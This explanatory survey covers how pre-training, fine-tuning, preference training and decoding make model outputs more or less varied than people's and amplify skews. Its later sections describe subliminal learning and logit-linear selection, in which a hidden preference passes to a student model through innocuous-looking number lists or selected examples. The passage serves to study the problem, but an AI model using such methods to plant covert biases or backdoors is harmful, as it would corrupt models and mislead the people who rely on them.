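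Scale helps much less when the information is almost entirely missing. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied image captions, where people have little reason to write "there are no parrots" or to say which of two animals is on the left. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, describe a spatial relation visible in the picture, and that negation is equally rare. Models trained on LAION had to choose which of four captions of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red" was true. They scored about 12%, when guessing would give 25%, because they tended to ignore the "not". Larger models and more data barely helped. Several commercial models from 2024 did much better on most of the tests, but their training data is private, so the reason is unclear.

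Kamath and colleagues also showed that people can supply the missing information if asked. When annotators captioned 100 photographs under ordinary instructions, 2% of the captions contained a negation, compared with 52% when the instructions asked for it. People find the tests trivial, so the caption writers do not share the models' failure. The models fail because they learn only from what the caption writers chose to say. A person who can learn about something only from what others say has similar trouble. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals were consistent with the poor information in sighted people's speech.

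### What a perfect learner would reproduce

Both pre-training and supervised fine-tuning penalise a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If 60% of the texts continue with A and 40% with B, and the model gives A a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.6 × log(q) − 0.4 × log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), so q = 0.6, where the loss is 0.67. Raising q to 0.9 increases the loss to 0.98, and at q = 1 it is infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to something that happens 40% of the time. This objective therefore penalizes the concentration on the winning answer that preference training rewards.

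The same holds for any number of options. The average loss equals the entropy of the data, which no model can reduce, plus KL(p, q), the KL divergence of the model's distribution q from the data's distribution p. The divergence is zero only when p and q are identical. If the model's proportions differ from the data's at this stage, the cause must be too few examples, a model that cannot represent the proportions, or training that fails to reach the best fit.

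### Too much variety and too little

Researchers who use language models to stand in for survey respondents often report that the answers are less varied than people's, and some take this to be an inherent limit of the technology. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, test that claim. They measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

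C(p) = the sum of p(a)² over all answers a

For a 60/40 split, the collision probability, or the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The collision ratio R divides the model's collision probability by that of the people it should match. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion, or too much variety. A model that always answered A would have a collision probability of 1 and a ratio of 1.92, so it would offer about half as many effective choices as the people do. For long outputs that almost never match exactly, a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces the exact match.

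To see where errors come from, imagine training many models, each on a fresh sample from the same population. Let b be the difference between their average distribution and the true one. Skobelev and colleagues show that

average C(q) − C(p) = variance + |b|² + 2 × (p · b)

The variance measures how much the models differ from one another, and |b|² is the squared bias. Neither can be negative, so both push towards mode collapse. The last term, called target-bias alignment, is positive when the average model gives extra probability to answers that are already common and negative when it gives extra probability to rare ones. When negative, it can outweigh the other two. The table shows three cases for a population split 60/40.

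| Trained models | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Change in collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half give 80/20, half give 40/60 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | +0.08 |
| All give 70/30 | 0 | 0.02 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| All give 50/50 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

In the first case, the models are right on average, but each one is wrong because half exaggerate the majority and half reverse it, depending on which examples they happened to be trained on. A developer who trains only one model would find a bias that the population doesn't have and that might disappear if the model were retrained on a new sample.

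Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the error:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p, q)

Collision probability is an average, over pairs of answers, of a number between 0 and 1, so the model's value and the population's can differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. (Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal.) Pinsker's inequality caps that distance at the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs. That divergence is twice the divergence between the distributions of single answers, so the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence.

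Since KL(p, q) is the avoidable part of the training loss, a model that gets close enough to the lowest possible loss must also get close to the right level of variety. The bound is often loose. For a 60/40 population and a 50/50 model, it allows an error of 0.14 when the actual error is 0.02. It is also weaker for longer answers because divergence adds up over tokens. Once the total reaches 1, the bound no longer rules out any error.

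**Artificial languages.** In the first experiment, researchers trained 10,000 small models on each of two invented languages with known probabilities, using 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes. For one language, the models started from random weights and spread probability too widely, so their collision probability was about a quarter of the correct value. After training, they were still too varied at the smallest sample sizes but too repetitive at most of the larger ones. For the other language, the researchers first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens, which gave them about five times the correct collision probability. After 500 training sequences it was still about 4.5 times the correct value, and differences between the models accounted for all of the excess. The alignment term never contributed more than 31% of the gap, so the starting preference for common tokens was not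 the main cause.

**Opinion surveys.** The second experiment used real answers from two American surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and from the World Values Survey. Skobelev and colleagues gave four small instruction-tuned models a persona, such as a woman of a certain age, region and education, followed by a survey question with lettered options. They read the probability of each letter directly, so decoding did not affect the results. They compared these probabilities with the answers of real people in the same demographic group, for more than 34,000 combinations of question and group.

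Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. Fine-tuning on a small number of human answers made Qwen3.5-2B worse, raising its ratio on the General Social Survey to 2.22. But beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys, and with all the data they were within 2%. Against respondents the researchers had not used for training or for checking its progress, the final ratios were between 1.03 and 1.08.

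Three thousand examples is about eight answers for each of the 376 questions from the General Social Survey, spread over thousands of groups. The models therefore probably learned how varied people's answers are well before they learned what each group thinks. The collision ratio does not distinguish the two, because a model that splits its answers 40/60 when people split 60/40 still has a perfect ratio of 1. The variety of Qwen3.5-2B's answers was about right from the start, yet on a typical question at least 32% of its probability was on the wrong answers. With all the data, the misplaced share fell to between 6% and 11% across the models and surveys.

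**Computer programs.** The third experiment used CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming problems. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers compared their structure by counting the edits needed to turn one program into another. Before fine-tuning, the two Gemma models were too repetitive, with ratios of 1.04 and 1.64, and the two Qwen models were too varied, with ratios of 0.74 and 0.84. After fine-tuning, all four ratios were between 0.92 and 1.00. The initial Qwen ratios are less reliable because the comparison left out programs that were not valid Python, and most of the Qwen programs were invalid. One Qwen model produced only 13.5% valid programs.

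The experiments are good evidence against the claim that language models inevitably give less varied answers than people. The models' answers were sometimes too uniform and sometimes too varied, and more data from the target population corrected both kinds of error. But the survey models were tested on the same questions they had trained on, so the result doesn't show that they would be right about a new question. The result also applies only to supervised fine-tuning. Skobelev and colleagues point out that more data cannot close a gap created by the training objective, and that preference training can create such a gap.

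### Errors that favour one side

Earlier research on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, explains why learning errors can consistently favour one group. Leino, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, traced some of the bias amplification to weak features, which are only slightly informative. When data is scarce, gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to give these features too much weight. The errors roughly cancel if equal numbers of weak features point to each category, but if most point to one category, the classifier chooses it too often.

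Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a photograph of a kitchen shows a man or a woman. Twenty objects in the room are each weak evidence for a woman, and each should add 0.05 to the log-odds of a woman, for a total of 1. The person's face is evidence for a man with a weight of 1.5, so the correct answer is "man". If the classifier has learned a weight of 0.1 for each object, the objects add up to 2 and outweigh the face, so it answers "woman". In the experiments, choosing features to remove this imbalance reduced the bias without reducing accuracy.

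Some amplification improves accuracy. If 60% of cases belong to one category and the features carry no information about which ones, always guessing that category is right 60% of the time, while guessing it at random 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time. A classifier built for accuracy will therefore turn a 60/40 split in its training data into a 100/0 split in its predictions, even with unlimited data.

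A model that is too simple causes a different problem. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2025) analyse ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. They measure the gap in error between two groups, both with one shared model and with a separate model for each group. The shared model amplifies bias if its gap is larger.

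A stripped-down case shows how this happens. Suppose the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of some input in group 1, which supplies 90% of the data, but does not change with the input in group 2. A single model with one weight w has to minimise

0.9 × (w − 1)² + 0.1 × w² + λ × w²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is w = 0.9/(1 + λ). With no penalty, w is 0.9, and the squared error is 0.01 for group 1 but 0.81 for group 2. Separate models would fit both groups perfectly. More data with the same mix of groups wouldn't help, because one weight cannot describe both. With λ = 0.8, w falls to 0.5 and both groups have an error of 0.25, and with a stronger penalty group 1 does worse than group 2.

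The full theory covers far more complicated cases, including a simplified neural network, and reaches a similar conclusion. There can be a best penalty, or a best time to stop training, for avoiding amplification, and making the model larger does not always remove the gap between groups. In the simple case, making errors equal across groups raises the average error from 0.09 to 0.25. Like Hooker's evidence and the work on weak features, the theory is about prediction errors, not a chatbot's opinions.

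### How decoding changes the proportions

Always taking the most probable option turns a perfectly learned 60/40 split into 100/0. Sampling at a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, so 60/40 becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or about 69/31.

Truncation removes unlikely options altogether. The common top-p rule keeps the smallest set of top-ranked options whose probabilities add up to at least p. Top-k keeps a fixed number of top-ranked options, and min-p drops any option whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely option's. The table shows what happens to four views with shares of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%, if each takes a single token to express.

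| Decoding rule | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 81% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 61% | 22% | 17% | 0% |
| Always the top option | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The top-p rule changes the larger shares only slightly, but it removes the fourth view, which one person in ten holds. That view will never appear, no matter how many answers a user samples.

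Most answers are longer than one token, and decoding rules act on each token in turn without comparing whole answers. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 60% as its first word and "Yes" 40%. After "No" it continues with one of three equally likely reasons, and after "Yes" it always gives the same reason. The four possible answers are then one "Yes" with a probability of 40% and three versions of "No" with 20% each. Choosing the most probable token at each step gives "No", but the most probable whole answer is "Yes". A temperature of 0.5 normally squares the probability of each token and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives "No" 69% of the time. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole answers would give "No" only 43% of the time.

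The exponent that preference training produces applies to the probability of a whole answer, while temperature applies to each token, so the exponent is not quite equivalent to a low temperature for answers longer than one token. Its effect on an opinion depends on how many ways the model can word that opinion.

A model that always outputs the most probable next token can give the minority's answer when the majority words its answer in several ways. Suppose 40% of people answer "Yes", and the 60% who disagree begin equally often with "No", "Never" and "Absolutely not". Each of those three openings has a probability of 20%, so the model always answers "Yes". The decoding rule introduces this bias, since the training data and the trained model's probabilities both still favor disagreement.

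### Why raising the temperature is not enough

Higher temperatures add variety but also make the text less coherent, as Slocum and colleagues found with Mistral-7B. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, two equally good words share 99.9% of the probability and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1%. Each unsuitable token is still very unlikely at higher temperatures, but there are so many that the chance of choosing one of them rises to 23% at a temperature of 1.5 and 83% at 2.

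In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that this trade-off comes from the model's probabilities, not from a poor choice of decoding rule. They describe two faults. The first is that good and bad tokens are mixed together in the model's ranking, so no cutoff can keep the good continuations and drop the bad ones. In a story that began with "In", the token that one Qwen model ranked 507th led to "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt", which another model, acting as judge, gave full marks. The 508th was a Chinese word that spoiled the sentence, but "Darth", ranked 35,007th, led to another story with full marks.

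The second fault is in the shape of the distribution, which gives the first few tokens far too much of the probability even when all the good tokens rank at the top. Banayeeanzade and colleagues analyse an idealised model in which each token is less probable than the one above it by a constant factor. If two words are equally suitable and the model is to produce one or the other 99% of the time, their probabilities have to be 90% and 9%. Requiring correct output therefore turns what should be an even split between the two words into 91/9.

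Both kinds of loss compound as an answer gets longer. After ten such choices between two words, there are 1,024 good answers, but the output is only as varied as an even choice among 21 of them. A cutoff that keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of twenty steps leaves only 12% of the good answers possible.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured these faults in 14 models. Larger models ordered their tokens slightly better but still had the problem. To estimate how much variety the bad ordering removes, the researchers restricted a model's first two tokens to those the judge had approved. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much the outputs differ in meaning, the restricted outputs scored 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best standard cutoff and 0.25 for no cutoff. The scores varied widely between runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The judge's labels are also imperfect, since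 they matched people's about 81% of the time.

In simpler tasks, the researchers knew every correct answer. When they asked for a random American state, they tested a rule that kept the model's top-ranked tokens at each step, using only the number of valid tokens to set the cutoff. This rule could produce every state evenly and without errors, so the model had ranked the valid tokens first, and the standard rules had failed because they put the cutoff in the wrong place. When the researchers asked for random digits with a limit on their sum, even this rule fell short, so the model's ranking was wrong too.

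The target in these tasks is an even spread of answers, as in the experiment with 1 and 2. The tasks show how hard it is to recover rare answers, but they don't measure how far a model's opinions are from the public's.

### What a user can undo

Users can undo any bias the decoding rule added if the product lets them change the sampling settings. At a temperature of 1 with no truncation, each token is sampled with the probability the model assigns it. This restores any view that top-p sampling removed, but it may also lead to more errors in long answers.

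A higher temperature can sometimes also correct a distortion from training. If training has turned a 60/40 split into 69/31, a temperature of 2 restores the original split, provided that the answer is a single token and the user knows how much to correct. Correcting the 55/45 split that preference training raised to 88/12 would take a temperature of 10. That could work for a choice between two letters, with every other token excluded, but it would make a paragraph unreadable.

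Changing the temperature does not change the order of the options from most to least likely. If a model gives a 40% probability to the answer that 60% of people prefer, raising the temperature brings the two answers closer to equal but never puts the preferred one ahead. Temperature also cannot correct for who wrote the text. In the example of the news comments, a perfectly trained model at a temperature of 1 gives view A 57.5% of the time. A higher temperature moves that towards 50%, but never down to 47.5%, the share of commenters who hold the view.

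## Experiments that train models on data of known composition

Researchers who assemble a model's training data themselves can find out what causes a skew in its output. They can train two copies of a model in the same way, one on data in which 60% of the answers favour A and one on data in which 40% do. Any difference between the copies, beyond the usual variation between training runs, must come from the mixture. They can also keep the mixture fixed and change the training method to see the method's effect. Skobelev and colleagues used this design with artificial languages to study how varied a model's output is. The design can also show which side a model favours, and by how much.

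### Gender in photographs

The early work was on image recognition, and it used existing collections of photographs whose skew researchers could count but had not set. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model on imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and with who is doing it. They kept 212 activities that people perform, with about 60,000 photographs. For each activity, they calculated a bias score towards men:

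b = pictures with a man / (pictures with a man + pictures with a woman)

In the training data, men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures. When the trained model labelled new pictures from the same collection, it labelled the cook as a man in only 16% of them. Amplification is the change in the share of whichever gender the training data favours. For cooking it was 17 percentage points, because the women's share rose from 67% to 84%. The average was 5 points over all activities and 7 points for activities in which one gender had at least 70% of the training pictures. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification.

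Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, pointed out that this measure combines two kinds of error. A model that labels both gender and activity may wrongly label a person as painting because she is a woman, or wrongly label a person as a woman because the person is painting. Wang and Russakovsky measure the two separately. To measure the effect of gender on activity, they compare the share of pictures actually showing women that the model labels "painting" with the true share, then do the same for men. To measure the effect of activity on gender, they compare the share of pictures actually showing painting that the model labels "woman" (or "man") with the true share. A change counts as positive if it strengthens a correlation already in the data, and the final figure is the average for the two genders.

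Suppose a collection has pictures of 40 women and 40 men, and 30 of the women and 10 of the men are painting. Model 1 always gets the gender right but labels 36 of the 40 women and 4 of the 40 men as painting. Model 2 always gets the activity right but labels 36 of the 40 painters as women.

| | True labels | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures labelled "painting" | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, labelled "woman" | 30 | 36 | 36 |
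| Amplification, 2017 measure | – | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Effect of gender on activity | – | 0.15 | 0 |
| Effect of activity on gender | – | 0 | 0.15 |

The 2017 measure gives both models the same score, although they need different fixes. A developer could fix Model 2 by removing gender labeling from its task, but this would not help Model 1.

The distinction also matters in real data. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that Zhao and colleagues had used for a second test, 70% of the people pictured with keyboards were men. In the model's output, the figure was 83%. The increase came from labelling too many people near keyboards as men, not from adding keyboards to pictures of men, where the model detected them too rarely.

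The 2017 measure can also get the direction of a bias wrong. Men were 56% of the people pictured with ovens in COCO, so the measure classed ovens as associated with men. But men were about 71% of the people in the whole collection, so ovens were associated with women. When the model exaggerated that association, the measure counted the change as a reduction in bias. Both measures can miss a skew that appears only in combinations of labels, so *Men Also Do Laundry* extends them to cover combinations. In imSitu, for example, men tend to be shown unloading packages outdoors, while women are shown unloading laundry or dishes indoors.

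Most of the amplification that Zhao and colleagues found in COCO may have come from the final step, in which the model uses a cutoff to turn a score into a label. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men when 71.2% were. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cutoff so that the model predicted the right number of men, and the average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' own correction, which adjusts predictions across a whole set of pictures to keep the gender ratios near those in the training data, reduced it only to 0.021. The cutoff has the same role as decoding in a language model, which also turns scores into output.

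### Images with an artificial group

In *A systematic study of bias amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) sorted simple datasets of small images, such as pictures of clothing, into two classes. They inverted some of the images and treated inversion as the "group", in place of an attribute such as gender. They controlled the skew by choosing what share of each class to invert. People have no prejudices about inverted images, so any amplification had to come from how the model learned.

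The strength of amplification was related to the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence, and to the amount of training data. It could also change greatly during a single training run. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class.

Suppose half the pictures in a dataset are of shirts, and that 75% of the shirts and 25% of the other garments are inverted. A model that can already detect inversion but can't yet recognise a shirt does best by labelling all the inverted pictures, and only those, as shirts. It is right 75% of the time, but 100% of the pictures it labels as shirts are inverted, compared with 75% of the actual shirts. Once it can recognise shirts, it no longer needs the shortcut. The exaggeration here arises because inversion is easier to recognise than shirts, which differs from the cause that Leino and colleagues identified, in which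 scarce data leads a model to put too much weight on weak clues.

### Opinions mixed in known proportions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran a controlled experiment on opinions using multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They used half of these for training, each rewritten in 25 ways, and kept the other half for testing.

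For each pair, they built eleven training sets with the same questions and number of examples, raising the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They used each group's most common answer to represent the whole group, so a group that split 55/45 was treated as unanimous. On many of the party questions, Democrats and Republicans also gave similar spreads of answers. A 60/40 mixture therefore doesn't represent the opinions of a population that is 60% Democratic.

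The researchers trained three small base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. They compared SFT and DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same prompt several times and learns from the relative rewards of those answers. All five training paths began with SFT. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so only the last stage introduced the skew.

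The agreement score compares the number of questions on which the model's answer matches each group:

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

The amplification score measures how much further the agreement score (Agr) is from 0.5 than p, the first group's share of the training examples. It is Agr − p when p is above 0.5, and p − Agr when p is below 0.5. After SFT on data that was 60% Democratic, Llama-3.1-8B had an agreement score of 0.72 and so an amplification score of 0.12. If every answer to the 100 party questions used in training matched one of the two groups, an agreement score of 0.72 would mean 72 Democratic answers and 28 Republican ones. With data that was 40% Democratic, the agreement score was 0.26 and the amplification score was 0.14.

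The table shows amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures that were neither balanced nor one-sided. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
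| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

On covered questions, the average was positive for 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and path. The effect of GRPO varied between models. After SFT and then GRPO, the averages were 1 to 3 points for Qwen and 8 to 15 for the other two models.

Amplification persisted when the researchers mixed the opinions with five times as many general-knowledge questions, and when they started from models already trained as assistants. It also appeared when they tested models on the exact wording used in training, so it did not come from generalising to new wording.

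### Why the training methods differ

Much of the amplification measured after SFT may come from the agreement score, which counts only the answer with the highest probability. This has the same effect as decoding that always picks the most probable option. The SFT objective rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data, but a model that had learned a 60/40 split perfectly on every question would still have the Democratic answer on top every time and an agreement score of 1. The probabilities were much less lopsided than the agreement scores. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0, when all the options are equally likely, to 1, when one is certain, and found that it was below 0.25 after SFT on balanced data.

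To check this, Liu and colleagues also compared the model's full distribution of answers with those of the two groups. Amplification fell for all five paths, most for SFT, but remained positive. This second score is also inconclusive, because it can show amplification where there is none. Suppose Democrats split 60/40 on a question and Republicans 40/60. A model that exactly reproduced a 60/40 training mixture would match the Democrats perfectly and score 1, which counts as an amplification of 0.4.

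DPO concentrates the probabilities. After DPO on balanced data, confidence was about 0.7. At the β of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used, the theory of preference training predicts that a 60/40 split will become 98/2 if the model starts neutral. This implies an agreement score near 1 for Llama trained on 60% Democratic data, but its score was only 0.75. Training may have stopped short of the optimum, or the mixture for individual questions may have differed from the overall 60/40.

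GRPO's results depart furthest from theory. Liu and colleagues used it without a KL penalty, so the best strategy is to give the majority's answer every time, yet the two paths that end in GRPO amplified least. They explain this by how GRPO works. For each prompt, the model produces eight answers, and the training program picks one group's answer as the target, choosing the first group with probability p. Answers that match the target get a reward of between 0.7 and 1, and the rest get nothing. The program then subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each and divides by their standard deviation. If all eight answers are the same, there is no difference to learn from. A model that gives one answer 99% of the time will produce eight identical answers for 92% of prompts, so it barely learns, whatever the target is. DPO leaves a model very confident, which may be why GRPO has so little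 effect after it.

A model can show low amplification on this measure and still fail to reflect divided opinion on individual questions. After DPO and then GRPO, confidence stayed above 0.85 for every mixture. Such a model gives the Democratic answer to some questions and the Republican answer to others, in roughly the right proportion overall, but it nearly always gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

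Reasoning also brought the agreement scores close to the proportions in the data, though the models still learned to favour whichever group was more common. In this version, the training examples for SFT and DPO included a short argument for the assigned answer, written by GPT-5.4, and the models wrote out their own reasoning before answering. The researchers generated only one chain of reasoning per question, always taking the most probable next token, so the experiment doesn't show whether repeated attempts at the same question would produce the two answers in proportion.

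### Opinions or option numbers

The models also shifted on questions they had not seen in training. Their agreement scores changed with the mixture while the first group's share was between 30% and 70%, then levelled off. The amplification scores were mostly negative because the shift was smaller than the change in the mixture. The shift looks like a general political or religious leaning that carries over to new topics.

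A test of the prompt format suggests that at least some of what the models learned was which option number to choose. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options on the covered questions, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too, so that more Democratic training data led to fewer Democratic answers. This would happen if a model had learned to answer "4" to a particular question and kept doing so after the Republican answer moved to that position. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, especially for models trained with more than SFT. A learned habit of choosing high or low numbers could also produce some of the shift on new questions. The experiment is good evidence that training can exaggerate a skew in its examples, but weaker evidence that the models acquired anything like a political outlook.

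### Removing an acquired preference

Liu and colleagues tested whether more training could undo a preference. They used SFT to produce eleven versions of Llama with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each version further on every mixture. A second round of SFT returned every version to even agreement at some mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic.

DPO on balanced data barely changed the models' preferences, as the theory predicts, because an even split gives neither answer a higher reward. Changing a strong preference therefore takes data that clearly favors the opposite answer. A model that had learned only Republican answers stayed Republican after DPO on data that was 60% Democratic, became roughly neutral at 70% and turned Democratic at 80%.

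The same model stayed Republican after GRPO even when the training rewarded only Democratic answers. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model produces, and this model presumably almost never produced a Democratic one. Combining DPO and GRPO made preferences harder still to remove in most cases. After SFT, DPO and GRPO, between 4 and 8 of the 11 starting versions, depending on the base model, couldn't reach an even balance of agreement, whatever the final mixture.

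A reversed preference can also be fragile. In one test, the researchers halved the change that the last training stage had made to the model's weights. When that stage had turned a Republican model Democratic, an average of 59% of its Democratic answers switched back. When both stages had favoured the same side, at most 1% switched. Two models with the same agreement score can therefore differ in how easily an older preference returns.

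### Transfer through data that does not display the trait

A model can also pick up a preference from data unrelated to that preference. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues took pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leanings and had each answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, a test of general knowledge or a set of school mathematics problems. They trained three smaller models on the answers, then asked these students the opinion questions.

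Students of teachers that favoured the first group agreed with that group more often than students of teachers with the opposite preference. This held on average for every training path, kind of task and student model. The effect was small, though. On covered questions, the teachers' agreement scores differed by an average of 63 points, while the students' differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model. The teachers' habits with option numbers may explain some of the students' difference, since the share of common-sense questions they answered with "1" ranged from 13% to 95%. These habits can't easily explain all of it, because the preference also passed to students through lettered answers and written-out mathematics.

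This kind of transfer can happen between a teacher and student built on different models. All the teachers were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and the student that changed most on covered questions came from a different family, OLMo.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported another form of transfer, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that isn't made up solely of numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student often says owls. This bias is new relative to the people who wrote the original training text, although the student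 inherited it from another model.

The effect is real but depends heavily on details of the set-up. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reproduced it with a preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher's bias came from a prompt, and none for more complex ideas, such as "AI is superior to humans". In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen's standard opening instruction while training a student to prefer wolves. When the test included the same instruction, 50% of the student's answers named a wolf, compared with 9% before training. Without the instruction, only 13% did.

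Nief and colleagues attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that takes relatively little computing power. LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a correction to them that is limited to a small number of directions. That number is called the rank. They found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they fine-tuned all the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that the pattern across ranks depended on the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank of 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

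But transfer does not require LoRA. Feng and colleagues got stronger transfer by using other constraints on how much a model can change, and by using more distinct examples. Full fine-tuning also worked when given far more data. They suspect that constrained training favours simple solutions. A student model could memorise thousands of small quirks in the number lists, but it would be simpler to make one change, towards a preference for cats, that accounts for many of them.

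Cloud and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. They argue theoretically that if two models begin with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject moves its weights toward the other's. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with families of small models that differ in known ways, mostly Pythia models with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students came to prefer the target animal more than any comparison student did, and in those cases the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, only 19% of students passed that test, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. A shared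 base model therefore isn't necessary, but transfer through number lists is usually far weaker without one.

Tang and colleagues also traced part of the transfer to how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. When they made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, the lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in the Pythia models. A slight excess of some numbers, which would mean nothing to a human reader, therefore carried part of the preference. In the OLMo models, the frequencies alone accounted for only 5 to 36% of the transfer, so the order and context of the numbers mattered more.

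Selecting existing examples can have a similar effect without a teacher writing anything. In a method called logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also tested, the experimenter starts with existing pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. A model scores each pair by how much an instruction such as "you love owls" would increase its preference for the better answer. The experimenter then trains a student on the highest-scoring pairs with DPO. Here a larger β made the bias stronger, and with a small β the bias did not appear. A larger β weakens majority amplification, however, so a developer who raises it to preserve minority opinions could make a model more likely to pick up a bias hidden in the choice of examples.

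## Comparisons of a model before and after each stage of training

When a developer publishes copies of a model saved between training stages, researchers can give each copy the same test and see at which stage a bias appears. Much of this research uses the OLMo models because their developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, releases these copies together with the training data.

These comparisons show at which stage a bias appeared but not why. Each stage can change the data, the objective and the prompt format at once, and its effect also depends on the model it starts from.

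### Where output loses its variety

The variety of a model's answers is easy to track through training because measuring it requires only repeated answers from each version. The variety is then compared with the base model's rather than people's. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning.

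The copies belong to three versions of the model, called Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think's SFT used 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, and Instruct's used 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning (RL). RL-Zero was trained from the base model with RL alone. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained, averaged over the tasks.

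| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Instruct's SFT increased variety, although SFT looks like the most damaging stage. It began from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model, and raised the variety left from 38% to 62%. SFT therefore reduced variety when the examples came from two models and increased it when they came from many sources. This fits the finding by Skobelev and colleagues that SFT moves a model towards the variety of its examples, whether that is higher or lower than the model's own. It isn't a clean test, because the content and format of the examples also changed.

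The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety because training changed them so little. They answered 49 to 61% of the school mathematics questions in GSM8K correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

Some of the variety that training removed consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than a tenth of the loss of variety remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. In story writing, variety fell by 63%, although an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think lost 78% of its variety on questions about contested values, but the measure can't show whether any viewpoints disappeared.

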